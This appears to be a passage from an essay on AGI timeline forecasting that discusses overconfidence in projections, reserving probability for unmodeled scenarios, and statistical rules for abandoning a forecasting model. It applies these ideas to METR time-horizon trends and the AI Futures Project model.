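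Projections did worse than measurements. Shlyakhter checked the United Nations' 1973 population projections for 1985 and official projections of American energy use in 1990. On the curve that best fits these data, almost half of the true values lie more than two standard deviations from the projection. He had to assume that the published low and high estimates were meant to cover 68% of outcomes. If the forecasters meant to cover more, they were even more overconfident. The 1987 energy projections came closer to the 1990 values than the 1983 projections did, but their ranges had also narrowed, so the misses were about as large relative to the stated uncertainty.

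Shlyakhter's remedy is to widen the stated range by a safety factor taken from past errors. For large errors, his curve gives the probability of missing by more than x stated standard deviations as roughly

exp(−x / (0.7u + 0.6))

where u measures overconfidence. It is about 1 for physical measurements and about 3 for population and energy projections. A range that covers 95% of outcomes has to extend 1.96 standard deviations each way if the errors are normal, 3.8 if u is 1, and about 8 if u is 3.

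Allowing for overconfident error ranges weakens the evidence against METR's 207-day trend. On Shlyakhter's full curve, the p-value for Claude Opus 4.6 rises from 0.003 to about 0.07 if u is 1 and 0.18 if u is 3. A forecaster who thinks their error ranges are as overconfident as those of past projections should therefore not be very surprised by this result.

The counts also give a rough estimate of the reserve. Suppose a sound model's 98% ranges miss 2% of the time and an unsound model's ranges always miss. If r is the reserve, the overall miss rate is 0.02 × (1 − r) + r, so a miss rate of 10% implies a reserve of about 8%, and 40% implies about 39%. The true reserve would be larger if an unsound model's ranges sometimes contained the outcome by luck.

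### Do these records apply to AGI?

Not all experts are overconfident. Hammitt and Shlyakhter point out that weather forecasters give accurate probabilities for rain, and that they benefit from forecasting many similar events and quickly learning the results. Doctors' estimates of their patients' chances of survival have also been fairly accurate.

AGI forecasters have no such practice. AGI will arrive at most once, and someone who forecasts it for 2045 may wait two decades to learn how good the forecast was. This makes them more like the population and energy forecasters, which favors the upper part of the 8% to 39% range. But forecasters can score their forecasts of next year's time horizon within months and correct their ranges.

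The comparison also calls for caution. Shlyakhter warned that the available records are usually only partly relevant, and that data on past misunderstandings can't prevent a new misunderstanding of a very different situation. His method corrects ranges that are too narrow, so a forecaster who has already widened a model's inputs to allow for past errors would double-count some of that doubt by adding a full reserve. Shlyakhter therefore advised applying the safety factor after the standard analysis is complete, and stating it openly so that others can reverse it.

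### What timeline forecasters have reserved

Published timeline models have mostly reserved less probability for unmodeled scenarios than these records suggest they should. Cotra reserved 10% for a compute requirement above all her anchors. Davidson gave an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible in his central and high estimates and 20% in his low one, and wrote that he set these weights by intuition. Like Cotra's 10%, they could only move the forecast date of AGI later.

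Cotra published probabilities for transformative AI of 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. If her 10% reserve for unmodeled scenarios contributes nothing before 2100, her anchors alone give about 9%, 52% and 87%. If she had made the reserve neutral, giving it a 30% chance before 2030, the 8% would have become 11%. The improvement is modest because the reserve was small. A 30% reserve with the same prediction would have given about 15%.

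The AI 2027 forecasters' own estimates differed from their model's results. In April 2025 the two versions of the model gave Lifland median dates of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030. He said he gave some weight to the possibility that the model used a poor framework or left out important factors, and some to other approaches, which mostly pointed to later dates.

Readers can't infer the size of the reserve from the gap between a model's median and a forecaster's overall median. In an invented example, a model gives a milestone a 65% chance by 2030, and two forecasters each give it 50% overall. The first reserves a third of their probability for unmodeled scenarios and gives the milestone a 20% chance by 2030 in those scenarios. The second reserves 60% and gives it a 40% chance. The first mostly trusts the model but expects a long delay if it fails, while the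 second mostly distrusts it. If a new result raises only the model's probability, to 80%, the first forecaster moves to 60% and the second to 56%. Publishing both the size of the reserve and the probability assigned within it would let readers distinguish the two views.

By January 2026, Lifland was moving the new model's median for an automated coder about a year and a half later and its median for AGI about a year and a half earlier. He thought the model made the last stretch before AGI too slow because it didn't include AI systems automating chip development or the wider economy. Keeping probability for unmodeled scenarios can therefore make the forecast for one milestone later and another earlier.

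### Halpern's review

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern reviewed Davidson's report and thought its range for AGI by 2036 was as reasonable as any other if the goal was a single estimate. But he said he wouldn't bet money on the conclusions. He objected that the report left out "unknown unknowns" and that Davidson had merged many models into a single probability.

Halpern suspected that Davidson had come up with more factors the longer he thought about the question, and that ten clever people in a room would come up with still more. For example, a government hostile to AI research might take power, or one country might attack another to stop it from building AGI first. Either event would change the chance of success partway through, which a model with a single unknown chance per trial handles badly. Davidson accepted that his report probably leaves out such considerations, and said that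 readers should take its results as one perspective rather than a comprehensive analysis.

Halpern's second objection is that a single probability doesn't show how confident we should be in it. A coin we know is fair and a coin we know nothing about both get a 50% probability of heads, but we should be much surer of the first estimate. Merging Davidson's models with a hyperprior hides the same difference. A reader who sees only the overall 8% can't tell whether every model gave about 8% or some gave 1% and others 18%.

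A Bayesian could reply that the two coins' forecasts still respond differently to evidence. After one head, the fair coin's probability of heads stays at 50%, while the other coin's rises to two thirds if its chance of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This reply works for someone who keeps the whole hyperprior, but not for a reader who sees only the merged number.

Halpern would rather keep the models separate, each with a weight that changes with the evidence, and choose the action that minimizes weighted regret. The regret of an action is how much worse it turns out than the best available action would have been. For each action, the forecaster multiplies the expected regret under each model by that model's weight and takes the maximum. They then pick the action with the smallest maximum.

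Davidson replied that combining the models is fine for someone who maximizes expected utility, the probability-weighted average payoff, but not for someone who follows certain other decision rules. Comparing decision rules would have required a more ambitious report that listed possible actions and their payoffs. He gave a toy example in which a funder must decide whether to invest in AI safety research.

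| | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

The funder has five models with equal weights. Four imply that AGI is far away and one implies that it is near. Investing has an expected utility of 3/5 and not investing has 1, so a funder who maximizes expected utility doesn't invest. Under weighted regret, investing has a regret of 1 if any of the four is right, and not investing has a regret of 2 if the fifth is right. Because the weights are equal, the funder can compare these regrets directly, and invests because its maximum regret is smaller.

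The two rules respond differently to how the funder divides up the models. The regret rule uses the largest weighted regret rather than the sum, so four models that agree count no more than one. If the funder merged the four into a single model with 80% of the weight, the weighted regrets would be 0.8 for investing and 0.4 for not investing, and the rule would recommend not investing, even though the probabilities and payoffs hadn't changed. Halpern doesn't think of the weights as a hyperprior, so he could reject that merger, but a forecaster using his rule then has to explain what the weights mean and how to decide when two models are different.

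Both rules treat a reserve as another model with its own weight and prediction. Under the regret rule, a small reserve can matter a great deal when one mistake is much worse than the other. If the loss from ignoring AGI were 20 instead of 2, a near-AGI scenario would justify investing even with only a twentieth of another model's weight, or slightly more. This is a reason to list severe scenarios explicitly, but it also lets anyone who can imagine a bad enough scenario strongly influence the decision.

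### Sooner or later

Doubt about a model is not a reason to expect AGI later. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten describes a "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" among critics of biological anchors, who reasoned that because the model could be wrong, AGI timelines were uncertain, and so they could keep believing that nothing unusual would happen. Alexander credits Yudkowsky with the answer that a forecast can be wrong in either direction, so the situation could also be more dangerous than the forecast implies.

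In his criticism of Cotra's biological anchors forecast, Yudkowsky argued that AGI would come sooner than it predicted. If current methods were going to take until the 2050s, he reasoned, researchers would have decades to find something better, so either current methods would work quickly or something would replace them. For example, if current methods have a 10% chance of producing AGI by some date, and new ones have an independent 15% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 23.5%. Alexander thinks this reasoning was basically right, although so far the fast progress has come from existing methods.

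This argument covers only extra routes to AGI. Halpern's examples of a hostile government and a war are obstacles, which can block every route at once. If there is a 20% chance that something stops all AI research before the date, the 23.5% falls to 18.8%.

The reserve's effect on a forecast also depends on the probability the model gives. Ord and colleagues considered the objection that extra uncertainty could lower an event's probability as easily as raise it. They agreed that this is true in general, but when the stated probability is extremely low, almost any other estimate is higher. When it is extremely high, almost any other estimate is lower. A hypothetical timeline model with a 20% reserve shows both effects.

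| AGI by | Model | Reserve | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| 2040 | 50% | 40% | 48% |
| 2060 | 90% | 65% | 85% |

Reserving probability for unmodeled scenarios makes both a very early and a very late arrival more likely but barely moves the median. The first row matters most to someone who mainly worries about being caught unprepared, because the reserve increased the probability there by more than half.

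### Varying the reserve

The calculations so far have used one size and one prediction for the reserve, and both are guesses. Statisticians who study how conclusions depend on doubtful assumptions have a method for this, called ε-contamination. The forecaster keeps the model's probabilities P, sets aside a share ε, and considers every distribution of the form

(1 − ε) × P + ε × Q

where Q can be any distribution in some set, or any distribution at all. The result is a range of forecasts instead of one. If the model gives AGI by a date the probability p, and Q can be anything, the lowest possible forecast is (1 − ε)p and the highest is (1 − ε)p + ε. The width of the range is always ε.

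| Reserve ε | Range if the model gives 1% | Range if the model gives 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95% to 5.95% | 28.5% to 33.5% |
| 20% | 0.8% to 20.8% | 24% to 44% |
| 50% | 0.5% to 50.5% | 15% to 65% |
| 90% | 0.1% to 90.1% | 3% to 93% |

This is a set of probabilities of the kind Halpern wanted, and it shows how much a forecast depends on the model being right. Suppose a government will start preparing for AGI if its probability by a certain date exceeds 10%. If the model gives 1%, the forecast stays below 10% whatever probability Q gives, provided the reserve is at most about 9%. With a larger reserve, the decision depends on Q. If the model gives 30%, the forecast stays above 10% whatever Q gives until the reserve reaches two thirds. The advice to prepare is much more robust here than the advice not to, and the government can see this without choosing an exact reserve.

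Allowing any distribution Q for the unmodeled scenarios is extreme, since it includes certainty that AGI arrives tomorrow. Suppose a forecaster reserves 20% for these scenarios and the model gives the date a 1% probability. If the forecaster assumes that Q gives the date between 5% and 50%, the range for the overall probability narrows from 0.8%–20.8% to 1.8%–10.8%. But limiting Q too tightly brings back the false precision the forecaster was trying to avoid.

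The range can also become useless after a surprise. Suppose the model gave an event a probability of 0.003, the forecaster kept a 20% reserve, and the event then occurs. If Q could have given the event any probability from 0 to 1, the updated reserve could be anywhere from 0% to 99%. If the forecaster had committed beforehand to a probability between 0.03 and 0.3 under Q, the updated reserve would be between 71% and 96%. The forecaster learns from the surprise only if they said something in advance about what the unmodeled scenarios would look like.

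A very large reserve causes a similar problem. With 90% in reserve, an improvement that raises the model's estimate from 1% to 20% changes the overall forecast by less than two points, so the forecaster has little reason to build or correct the model. If the forecaster also leaves Q unspecified, no result can count against the forecast, because some Q would have predicted it. Alexander treats the successors of biological anchors as fallible sources that can reduce near-total uncertainty to partial uncertainty. They can do this only if the reserve is small enough for the model's output to change the forecast.

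## Rules for abandoning a model

A forecaster who reserves some probability for possibilities outside the explicit model still has to decide when that model has failed badly enough to stop using it. Statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether this decision is a rough form of updating or something different in kind.

### Is rejection a kind of updating?

In principle, a Bayesian with a large enough set of hypotheses never needs to reject any of them. Those that predict badly lose weight, and a "discarded" model is one whose weight has fallen close to zero.

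*A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2010) shows how much a forecaster must anticipate when choosing a prior. Someone certain that a coin is fair must still expect even odds after 100 heads in a row. They can avoid this by spreading their prior over every possible bias. But if the coin then alternates between heads and tails for a long time, their posterior settles on a fair coin with independent flips, although any onlooker could predict the next flip. They could add alternation to the prior, along with every other pattern that would change their mind, but Weinstein compares this to making a chess player choose a complete strategy before the first move.

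Gelman and Shalizi argue that good statistical practice involves more than reweighting the hypotheses in a prior. They distinguish the statistician from the "Bayesian agent", an imaginary reasoner who can do only that and is certain that one of the hypotheses is exactly true. The statistician knows that none of them is, and therefore has to check the agent's work from outside the model.

Their example is a study of income and voting in the United States. They began with a model in which some states lean more Republican than others but income has the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the fitted curves against survey answers showed a poor fit, so they let the effect of income vary by state. They then found that the votes of rich and poor people differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election this model failed as well, and they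 expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of the models was true.

They add that there can be strong evidence against a theory before anyone has a replacement. By the early twentieth century, the orbit of Mercury and the photoelectric effect had made it clear that Newtonian physics would have to change, although relativity and quantum mechanics did not yet exist. This is compatible with Jeffreys's advice to keep using a law until a better one arrives, because a physicist can know that a law is wrong and still calculate with it.

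*Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian* (Kruschke, 2013) argues that a model check should end in an ordinary Bayesian calculation with a larger model. Kruschke generated 50 data points from a curve and fitted a straight line to them. The bend was easy to see, but a check comparing two end points with two middle points gave a posterior predictive p-value of 0.116, too high to reject the line. He then added a curvature term to the model and updated. The term's 95% interval ran from 0.20 to 0.26, well above zero. He also warned that analysts can keep trying test statistics until one gives a small p-value if they want to reject a model, or stop at the first that doesn't if they want to keep it.

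Kruschke's method still needs somebody to notice the bend before adding the term. He suggests that noticing may itself be Bayesian, with the mind choosing among a vast number of familiar patterns. Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Rejoinder to discussion of 'Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics'*, thought he might be right. They imagined that a computer programmed to do the whole job could easily fit models and perhaps expand them, but they did not see how it would judge whether simulated data looked different from real data.

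The other replies found gaps that Gelman and Shalizi largely conceded:

- Mayo pointed out that they had no rule for deciding when a misfit is large enough to act on. They answered that they were still struggling with this in their own applied work.
- Senn observed that statisticians choose a model because it fits the data, so the model's stated error rates don't describe the whole procedure that produced it.
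- Denny Borsboom wanted an account of how to build and confirm models as well as criticize them.
- Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, agreed with the criticism of standard Bayesian practice but not with the verdict on Bayesian confirmation theory. They wanted to keep the posterior odds between models as a relative measure. They also objected to treating a prior as a mere device for steadying estimates, since a forecaster who doesn't believe the prior learns less when it fails.

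A result by Weinstein narrows the disagreement. For any forecaster who sometimes abandons a model, there is a Bayesian with a more complicated prior who always makes the same forecast of the next observation. Suppose a forecaster treats a coin as fair but will switch to a 99% chance of heads after ten heads in a row. At the start, they put the probability of 20 heads in a row at 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. But multiplying the forecasts they would make before each flip gives 1/2¹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰, or about one in 1,100. The matching Bayesian gives this second figure from the start.

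Rejecting a model and updating a prior can agree on every next-step forecast and differ only about events beyond a possible switch of models. A rejection rule is more practical because nobody has to work out the more complicated prior in advance. Its disadvantage is that AGI may be many possible switches away, so the two approaches can differ most in forecasting its date.

### Ortoleva's rule

The economist Pietro Ortoleva gave rejection a precise form, the Hypothesis Testing model, in Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*. The forecaster needs a threshold, ε, and a prior over priors, ρ, which gives a weight to each candidate set of beliefs. In timeline forecasting each candidate is a complete model, so ρ resembles a hyperprior. The rule has four steps:

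1. Adopt the model with the largest weight in ρ and forecast with it alone.
2. When news arrives, find the probability that this model gave it.
3. If the probability is above ε, keep the model and update it by Bayes' rule.
4. If the probability is ε or less, return to ρ and multiply each model's weight by the probability it gave the news. Adopt the model with the largest product, and update it on the news.

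Step 4 also covers news to which the forecaster had given a probability of zero, for which Bayes' rule is undefined.

Suppose a forecaster uses a 1% threshold and has three models of METR's time horizon, with constant doubling times of 207 days, four months and three months. Their weights in ρ are 80%, 15% and 5%, so the forecaster starts with the 207-day trend. In the earlier check of this trend, a horizon at least as long as Claude Opus 4.5's had a probability of 0.06, and one at least as long as Claude Opus 4.6's had a probability of 0.003. The next table shows how Bayes' rule changes the weights after each event separately, using the same measurement error of 0.69 doublings.

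| Doubling time | Weight in ρ | After Opus 4.5 (at least 320 minutes) | After Opus 4.6 (at least 12 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 80% | 31% | 4% |
| Four months | 15% | 42% | 39% |
| Three months | 5% | 28% | 57% |

The 0.06 event is above the threshold, so the forecaster keeps the 207-day trend. This model contains only one growth rate, so Bayes' rule has nothing to update. The 0.003 event is below the threshold, so the forecaster goes back to ρ and adopts the three-month model.

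Ortoleva's rule reacts too little to the milder surprise and too much to the stronger one, compared with a Bayesian who forecasts with a weighted mixture of all three models. The 0.06 event cuts the Bayesian's weight on the 207-day trend from 80% to 31%, while the forecaster using the rule changes nothing. After the 0.003 event, the forecaster using the rule expects a horizon of 2,000 hours in about 22 months. The Bayesian gives that date a 57% probability, with 39% on about 30 months and 4% on about 50.

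Ortoleva offers the rule mainly as a description of how people behave. He gives several reasons for relying on one model at a time: estimating many models takes a lot of work, people tend to ignore unlikely possibilities, and simple theories sometimes predict better because they are less likely to fit noise.

*Weighting Competing Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2026) reports experiments that support this description. Participants saw a signal that either of two models might have produced, together with the correct conclusion under each model, and then reported their own belief. In a third of the answers, participants used only the model that fitted the signal best, and only 8% of answers matched Bayesian weighting. In half of the pairs comparing one person's answers to the two possible signals, the person's belief moved in the same direction after either signal. A forecaster with this habit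 could read both fast and slow progress as a sign that AGI is near.

Anyone who already has several complete timeline models can avoid these problems by keeping them all in a mixture. Ortoleva's threshold is more useful for detecting when every model in the mixture gave the news a low probability.

### What switching can cost

In the red button example, Alex was sure to lose money because he never updated his weights. Someone who changes models by any rule other than Bayes' rule is also exposed to a sure loss, and Weinstein worked out how large that loss can be.

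Suppose a forecaster gives a surprise a 1% chance. Under their current model, AGI by 2036 would have a 10% chance if the surprise happened. In fact they would then abandon the model for one that gives 50%. A bookmaker who knows this can make three trades at the forecaster's own prices:

- Before the surprise, the bookmaker pays the forecaster $0.10 for a ticket worth $100 if the surprise happens and AGI arrives by 2036.
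- Also before the surprise, the bookmaker sells the forecaster, for $0.50, a ticket worth $50 if the surprise happens.
- If the surprise happens, the bookmaker sells the forecaster, for $50, a ticket worth $100 if AGI arrives by 2036.

If there is no surprise, the forecaster has received $0.10 and paid $0.50, a loss of $0.40. If there is a surprise, the $50 payout covers the new ticket, the two $100 tickets cancel, and the loss is again $0.40.

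Weinstein proves that a loss of this kind can never exceed

α × M

where α is the probability, under the forecaster's initial beliefs, of ever abandoning the model, and M is the most that the bets made after the switch could lose. The proof is short. Judged by the initial beliefs, every bet accepted before a switch has an expected value of zero or more. Bets accepted after a switch matter only if a switch happens, which has probability α, and they lose at most M. The expected total is therefore no worse than −αM, and a certain loss can't be larger than the expected loss. In the example the limit is 1% of $50, or $0.50. With a 5% chance of switching and a $100 cap on later losses, it is $5.

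The limit is small only if α covers every test the forecaster will ever run. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would raise the limit on the same $100 to about $40. The limit also applies only to losses that are certain in advance. A forecaster can lose far more by betting on a false model, which Weinstein considers potentially the more important danger and a good reason to tolerate a little inconsistency.

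He also shows that every such scheme must include a bet placed before a switch whose outcome depends on events after the switch. So nobody can exploit a forecaster who bets only on the next measurement, but someone who commits money for decades based on a predicted AGI date is vulnerable.

### Switching when a rival pulls ahead

In *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), the economist Cuimin Ba describes a decision-maker who uses one model and keeps a rival in view. At each step, they calculate the rival's Bayes factor against the current model on the whole record so far, and switch if it exceeds a threshold greater than 1. They can switch back by the same rule. If the current model does badly, they still keep it unless the rival has done sufficiently better. A higher threshold represents greater difficulty in changing models, or more stubbornness. With a threshold of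 20, the forecaster would have left the 207-day trend for a four-month doubling time after Opus 4.6 if the Bayes factor was 28, as with the narrower measurement error, but stayed if it was 7, as with the wider one.

Ba mainly asks which wrong models can survive this process indefinitely. People's actions affect what data they see, so a wrong model can survive against every possible rival, including the true one, if its user can settle into behavior whose results the model predicts perfectly. An investor who is far too pessimistic about the stock market stays out of it and sees only the returns on safe assets. The pessimistic model predicts those returns correctly, so no rival can fit the data better. An investor who is far too optimistic buys shares, sees their returns and gradually learns the truth.

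To survive, a model must also start with beliefs close to the self-confirming ones. Ba proves that if the initial beliefs are more spread out, there is always some rival that will displace the model.

Someone who thinks AGI is decades away, and so records only whether it has arrived, is in much the same position as the pessimistic investor. The record will agree with the model every year until AGI arrives. To avoid this, the forecaster has to collect data that could favor a rival model, such as time horizons, before seeing any reason to do so under the current one.

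Whether a wrong model survives also depends on which rivals it is compared with. Ba finds that limiting the rivals to models that predict similar outcomes doesn't help a wrong model survive, because a rival that mixes a little of the truth into the model can beat it. Wrong models survive much more easily when the rivals must also come from the same family. For example, a monopolist who believes that demand falls in a straight line as prices rise might consider only slightly different straight lines. Similarly, a forecaster who compares one constant doubling time only with other constant doubling times will never find that progress is accelerating.

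Allowing unlimited rivals causes the opposite problem, because one of them will fit the noise in the data, and even the true model may then be discarded. Ba's results hold again if the number of rivals is limited and the threshold is high relative to that number. Ville's guarantee gives a rough idea of how high it needs to be. With a threshold of 20 and ten rivals fixed in advance, the chance that at least one ever displaces the true model could be as high as one in two. Raising the threshold to 200 lowers that limit to one in 20, the same as for a single rival at a threshold of 20.

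### Where the rules can go wrong

No theorem determines the right threshold. Under Ortoleva's rule, a 10% threshold would have meant rejecting the 207-day trend after Opus 4.5, while a 0.1% threshold would have meant keeping it even after Opus 4.6. Weinstein objects that the axioms behind the rule allow a threshold arbitrarily close to 1, so they barely restrict how a person changes their mind.

A forecaster can still compare the errors that each threshold would cause. Suppose they measure the horizon once, then again one or two years later, with the same measurement error of 0.69 doublings. The next table shows how often each threshold would reject the 207-day trend if the real doubling time were four months.

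| Threshold | Chance of rejecting a true trend | Chance of catching the error after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 56% | 97% |
| 1% | 1% | 30% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 69% |

A forecaster who chooses a 1% threshold over a 5% one will probably miss the model's error in the first year. That may be acceptable to someone planning for the 2040s, but probably not to a government that needs a year's warning. The threshold is a judgment about how much late detection matters, and forecasters can say so.

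How precisely a forecaster defines the evidence can matter as much as the threshold. On the 207-day trend, the expected horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 191 minutes. The probability of measuring 191 minutes, to the nearest minute, was about 0.4%, so a 1% threshold would have rejected the trend even if the measurement had matched the forecast. Using the probability of a horizon at least as long as the one measured avoids this problem.

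But the broader description distorts the choice of a successor. In the earlier table, the three-month model had a weight of 57% and the four-month model 39% after the news that Opus 4.6's horizon was "at least 12 hours". If the news is instead that the horizon was 12 hours, the weights become 32% and 56%, and Ortoleva's rule adopts the four-month model. The three-month model had gained weight from the probability it gave to horizons far above 12 hours, which METR did not observe. The forecaster should therefore use the broader description to decide whether to reject a model, and the actual measurement to weigh its successors. In a mixture, this correction moves some weight between models but doesn't reverse the whole forecast.

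*Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2021) shows that even a more exact description can have odd effects. For example, someone is certain that a coin will land heads or tails, but has two fallback beliefs. One, with weight 1/3, is that it will land on its edge, with a 7/8 chance of the normal edge and a 1/8 chance of a worn one. The other, with weight 1/6, is that it will land on one of two marked spots.

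If this person learns only that the coin showed neither face, they adopt the edge belief and give the marked spots zero probability. If they learn that it showed neither face and did not land on the normal edge, the edge belief scores 1/3 × 1/8 = 1/24, less than the 1/6 for the marked-spots belief. They then adopt the marked-spots belief and give the worn edge zero probability. A Bayesian who started from the edge belief would instead become certain of the worn edge.

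A forecaster who tests each small surprise separately can miss strong combined evidence against a model. If ten independent results each have a probability of 0.06 under the model, none falls below a 1% threshold, although the probability of all ten is about 6 × 10⁻¹³. Ortoleva's rule, strictly applied, tests everything learned so far together, so two such results, with a combined probability of 0.0036, are enough to reject the model. *Conditional Hypothesis Testing Systems under Non-Bayesian Updating* (Luo and Qian, 2022) proves that when everything is tested together, the order in which information arrives does not affect the final beliefs.

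But multiplying probabilities soon leads to rejecting good models too. If seven results match the model's median forecast exactly, each had a 50% chance of being at least that high. The product is 0.8%, so a 1% threshold would reject a model that had been right every time. Testing the average miss, measured in standard errors, works better. This gives a combined p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ for the ten surprising results and 0.5 for the seven perfect forecasts.

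The last difficulty is that a successor invented after the surprise can be chosen to fit it. A trend with a doubling time of 97 days passes exactly through the horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, and those two horizons favor it over the 207-day trend by more than 40 to 1. But the 97-day trend was drawn from the same data, so the fit shouldn't count in its favor. Ortoleva's rule avoids this problem because every successor already has a weight in ρ, but for the same reason it can't produce a new model.

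A new model should be credited only for how well it predicts later data. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours. Projected forward seven months to the release of GPT-6 Astra, that becomes 54 hours with a 97-day doubling time, 40 hours with a four-month doubling time, and 24 hours on the 207-day trend. Astra's reported horizon was about a working week, or 40 hours. The standard error at this length is about 1.1 doublings, so the comparison can't rule out any of the three.

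### A procedure

These results support a procedure with five steps:

1. **Write down the model's predictions and their spread before the data arrive.** Without the spread, nobody can tell a serious miss from an ordinary one.
2. **Fix the test statistic, the threshold and a total budget for rejection.** This prevents the search for a convenient statistic that Kruschke described. Weinstein shows that the forecaster need not foresee every test at the start. Whenever they plan a new one, they add its chance of rejecting the model, as the model itself calculates it at that moment, to a running total. If the total never exceeds 5%, the chance of ever abandoning a sound model is at most 5%.
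3. **Check the measurement before blaming the model.** Contamination or cheating can explain a surprising score as well as fast progress can, and an outside test can often settle which it was.
4. **Replace the part that failed before replacing the whole.** Faster algorithmic progress refuted one input of biological anchors and gave no reason to drop the link between effective compute and ability. If the fault lies in how the parts fit together, or if repairing one part makes another fail, the whole model has to go.
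5. **Test the successor on later data, and keep the old model beside it until then.** The successor fits the surprise by construction, so only new results can show whether it predicts better.

The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 is a good candidate for an abandonment rule because its parts make separate predictions that can be checked before AGI arrives. A forecaster could begin by running the model with inputs sampled from their distributions and recording a median and a 90% range for each quantity in the table.

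| Part of the model | What to record | What to replace if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute and researchers | Size of the largest training runs and of research staffs | The growth forecast |
| AI's effect on AI research | Measured speedup of research at AI companies | The estimate of how much AI contributes |
| Link between effective compute and time horizon | Horizon of each new system | The assumption that each doubling takes less effective compute than the last |
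| Horizon needed for an automated coder | Whether companies still need programmers at a given horizon | The requirement of about 125 years |

With a 5% budget, the forecaster could allot 1% to each part and keep 1% for a test they haven't thought of yet. They should also decide now how to treat cheating, since METR's horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on that choice.

Calculating the expected results in advance shows whether a test can distinguish a model from its alternative. The model's most disputed assumption is that each doubling of the horizon needs about 8% less effective compute than the one before. If effective compute grows enough for six doublings at the initial rate, the model predicts 7.8 doublings with this assumption and six without it. With a standard error of 0.69 doublings, the gap of 1.8 doublings is 2.7 standard errors, enough to pass a 1% threshold. If effective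 compute grows enough for only five doublings at the initial rate, the gap is 1.1 doublings and the p-value is about 0.05, which misses the threshold.

At METR's latest estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months, six doublings take nearly two years. They would turn a 40-hour horizon into one of 2,560 hours, which is more than a working year and far beyond the longest task in METR's enlarged suite. The forecaster therefore can't test the shape of the curve this way without far longer tasks. Until those exist, the forecaster can use new horizon measurements to tell whether progress is faster or slower than the model predicted, but not whether it is accelerating as the model assumes.

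AI's effect on research is easier to test soon. If a trustworthy measurement in 2027 found a speedup well outside the recorded range, the forecaster would first ask how the companies measured it, then replace only the model's estimate of that effect. Because the forecaster would have chosen the new estimate to match the 2027 figure, its first real test would be the speedup measured in 2028. The old estimate would be scored on the same figure.
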